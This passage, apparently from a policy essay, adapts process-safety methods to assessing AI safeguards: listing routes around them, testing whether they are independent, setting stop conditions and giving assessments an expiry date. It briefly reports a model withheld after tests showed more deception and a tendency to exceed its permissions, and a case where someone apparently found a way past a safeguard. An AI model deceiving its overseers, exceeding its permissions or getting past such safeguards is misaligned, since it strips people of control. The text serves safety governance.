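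The assessor should next list the routes that avoid the safeguard. LOPA requires a list of initiating events, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to identify how severe harm could happen. For each route, the assessor should record which safeguards apply and give no credit for the rest. Thezvi worries that the September guidelines also depend too much on listing known risks. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the risk from unknown routes too. One way to do this is to cap coverage, at 0.95 for example, until an independent team has searched for new routes and found none, though this is an inference and not part of any of these rules.

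An assessor should also ask for evidence before treating safeguards as independent. IEC 61511 and HSE's guidance both allow credit for a safeguard only if it is independent. For AI, OpenAI's guidelines suggest attacking the sandbox and its supporting services with the models they are meant to contain. It would follow that the company should also disable or deceive one safeguard at a time and measure how often the others still work, though the guidelines as reported don't mention this. Without such evidence, the assessor can use the failure probability of the better safeguard alone.

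The company should decide in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI's guidelines include pausing and returning to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its permissions. Its 2025 framework is less definite about safeguards already in use. If they seem not to be working, OpenAI will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. On 27 June, the responders also checked the information, and they let the test continue. Under a stricter condition, again an inference, the company would stop all activity that depends on a safeguard as soon as somebody finds a way past it, and a named person would have to justify starting again. Thezvi would also count blocked attempts as incidents, which would warn the company before any harm occurred.

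Finally, the assessment needs an expiry date. The EU code and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both require a company to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. A fixed date is an inference from process engineering, where the credit for a safety device depends on how often staff test it. If a device breaks unnoticed an average of λ times a year and staff test it every T years, its average failure probability is about λT/2. For a switch that breaks once in 50 years on average, that probability is about 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with a test every five years.

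AI safeguards can become less effective even while working as designed, because the models and the attackers change. The assessment should therefore expire on a set date or when the company changes the model, the safeguard or the way people use them, whichever comes first. For a cap on computing power, that date would have to fall well before better training methods use up the cap's safety margin.
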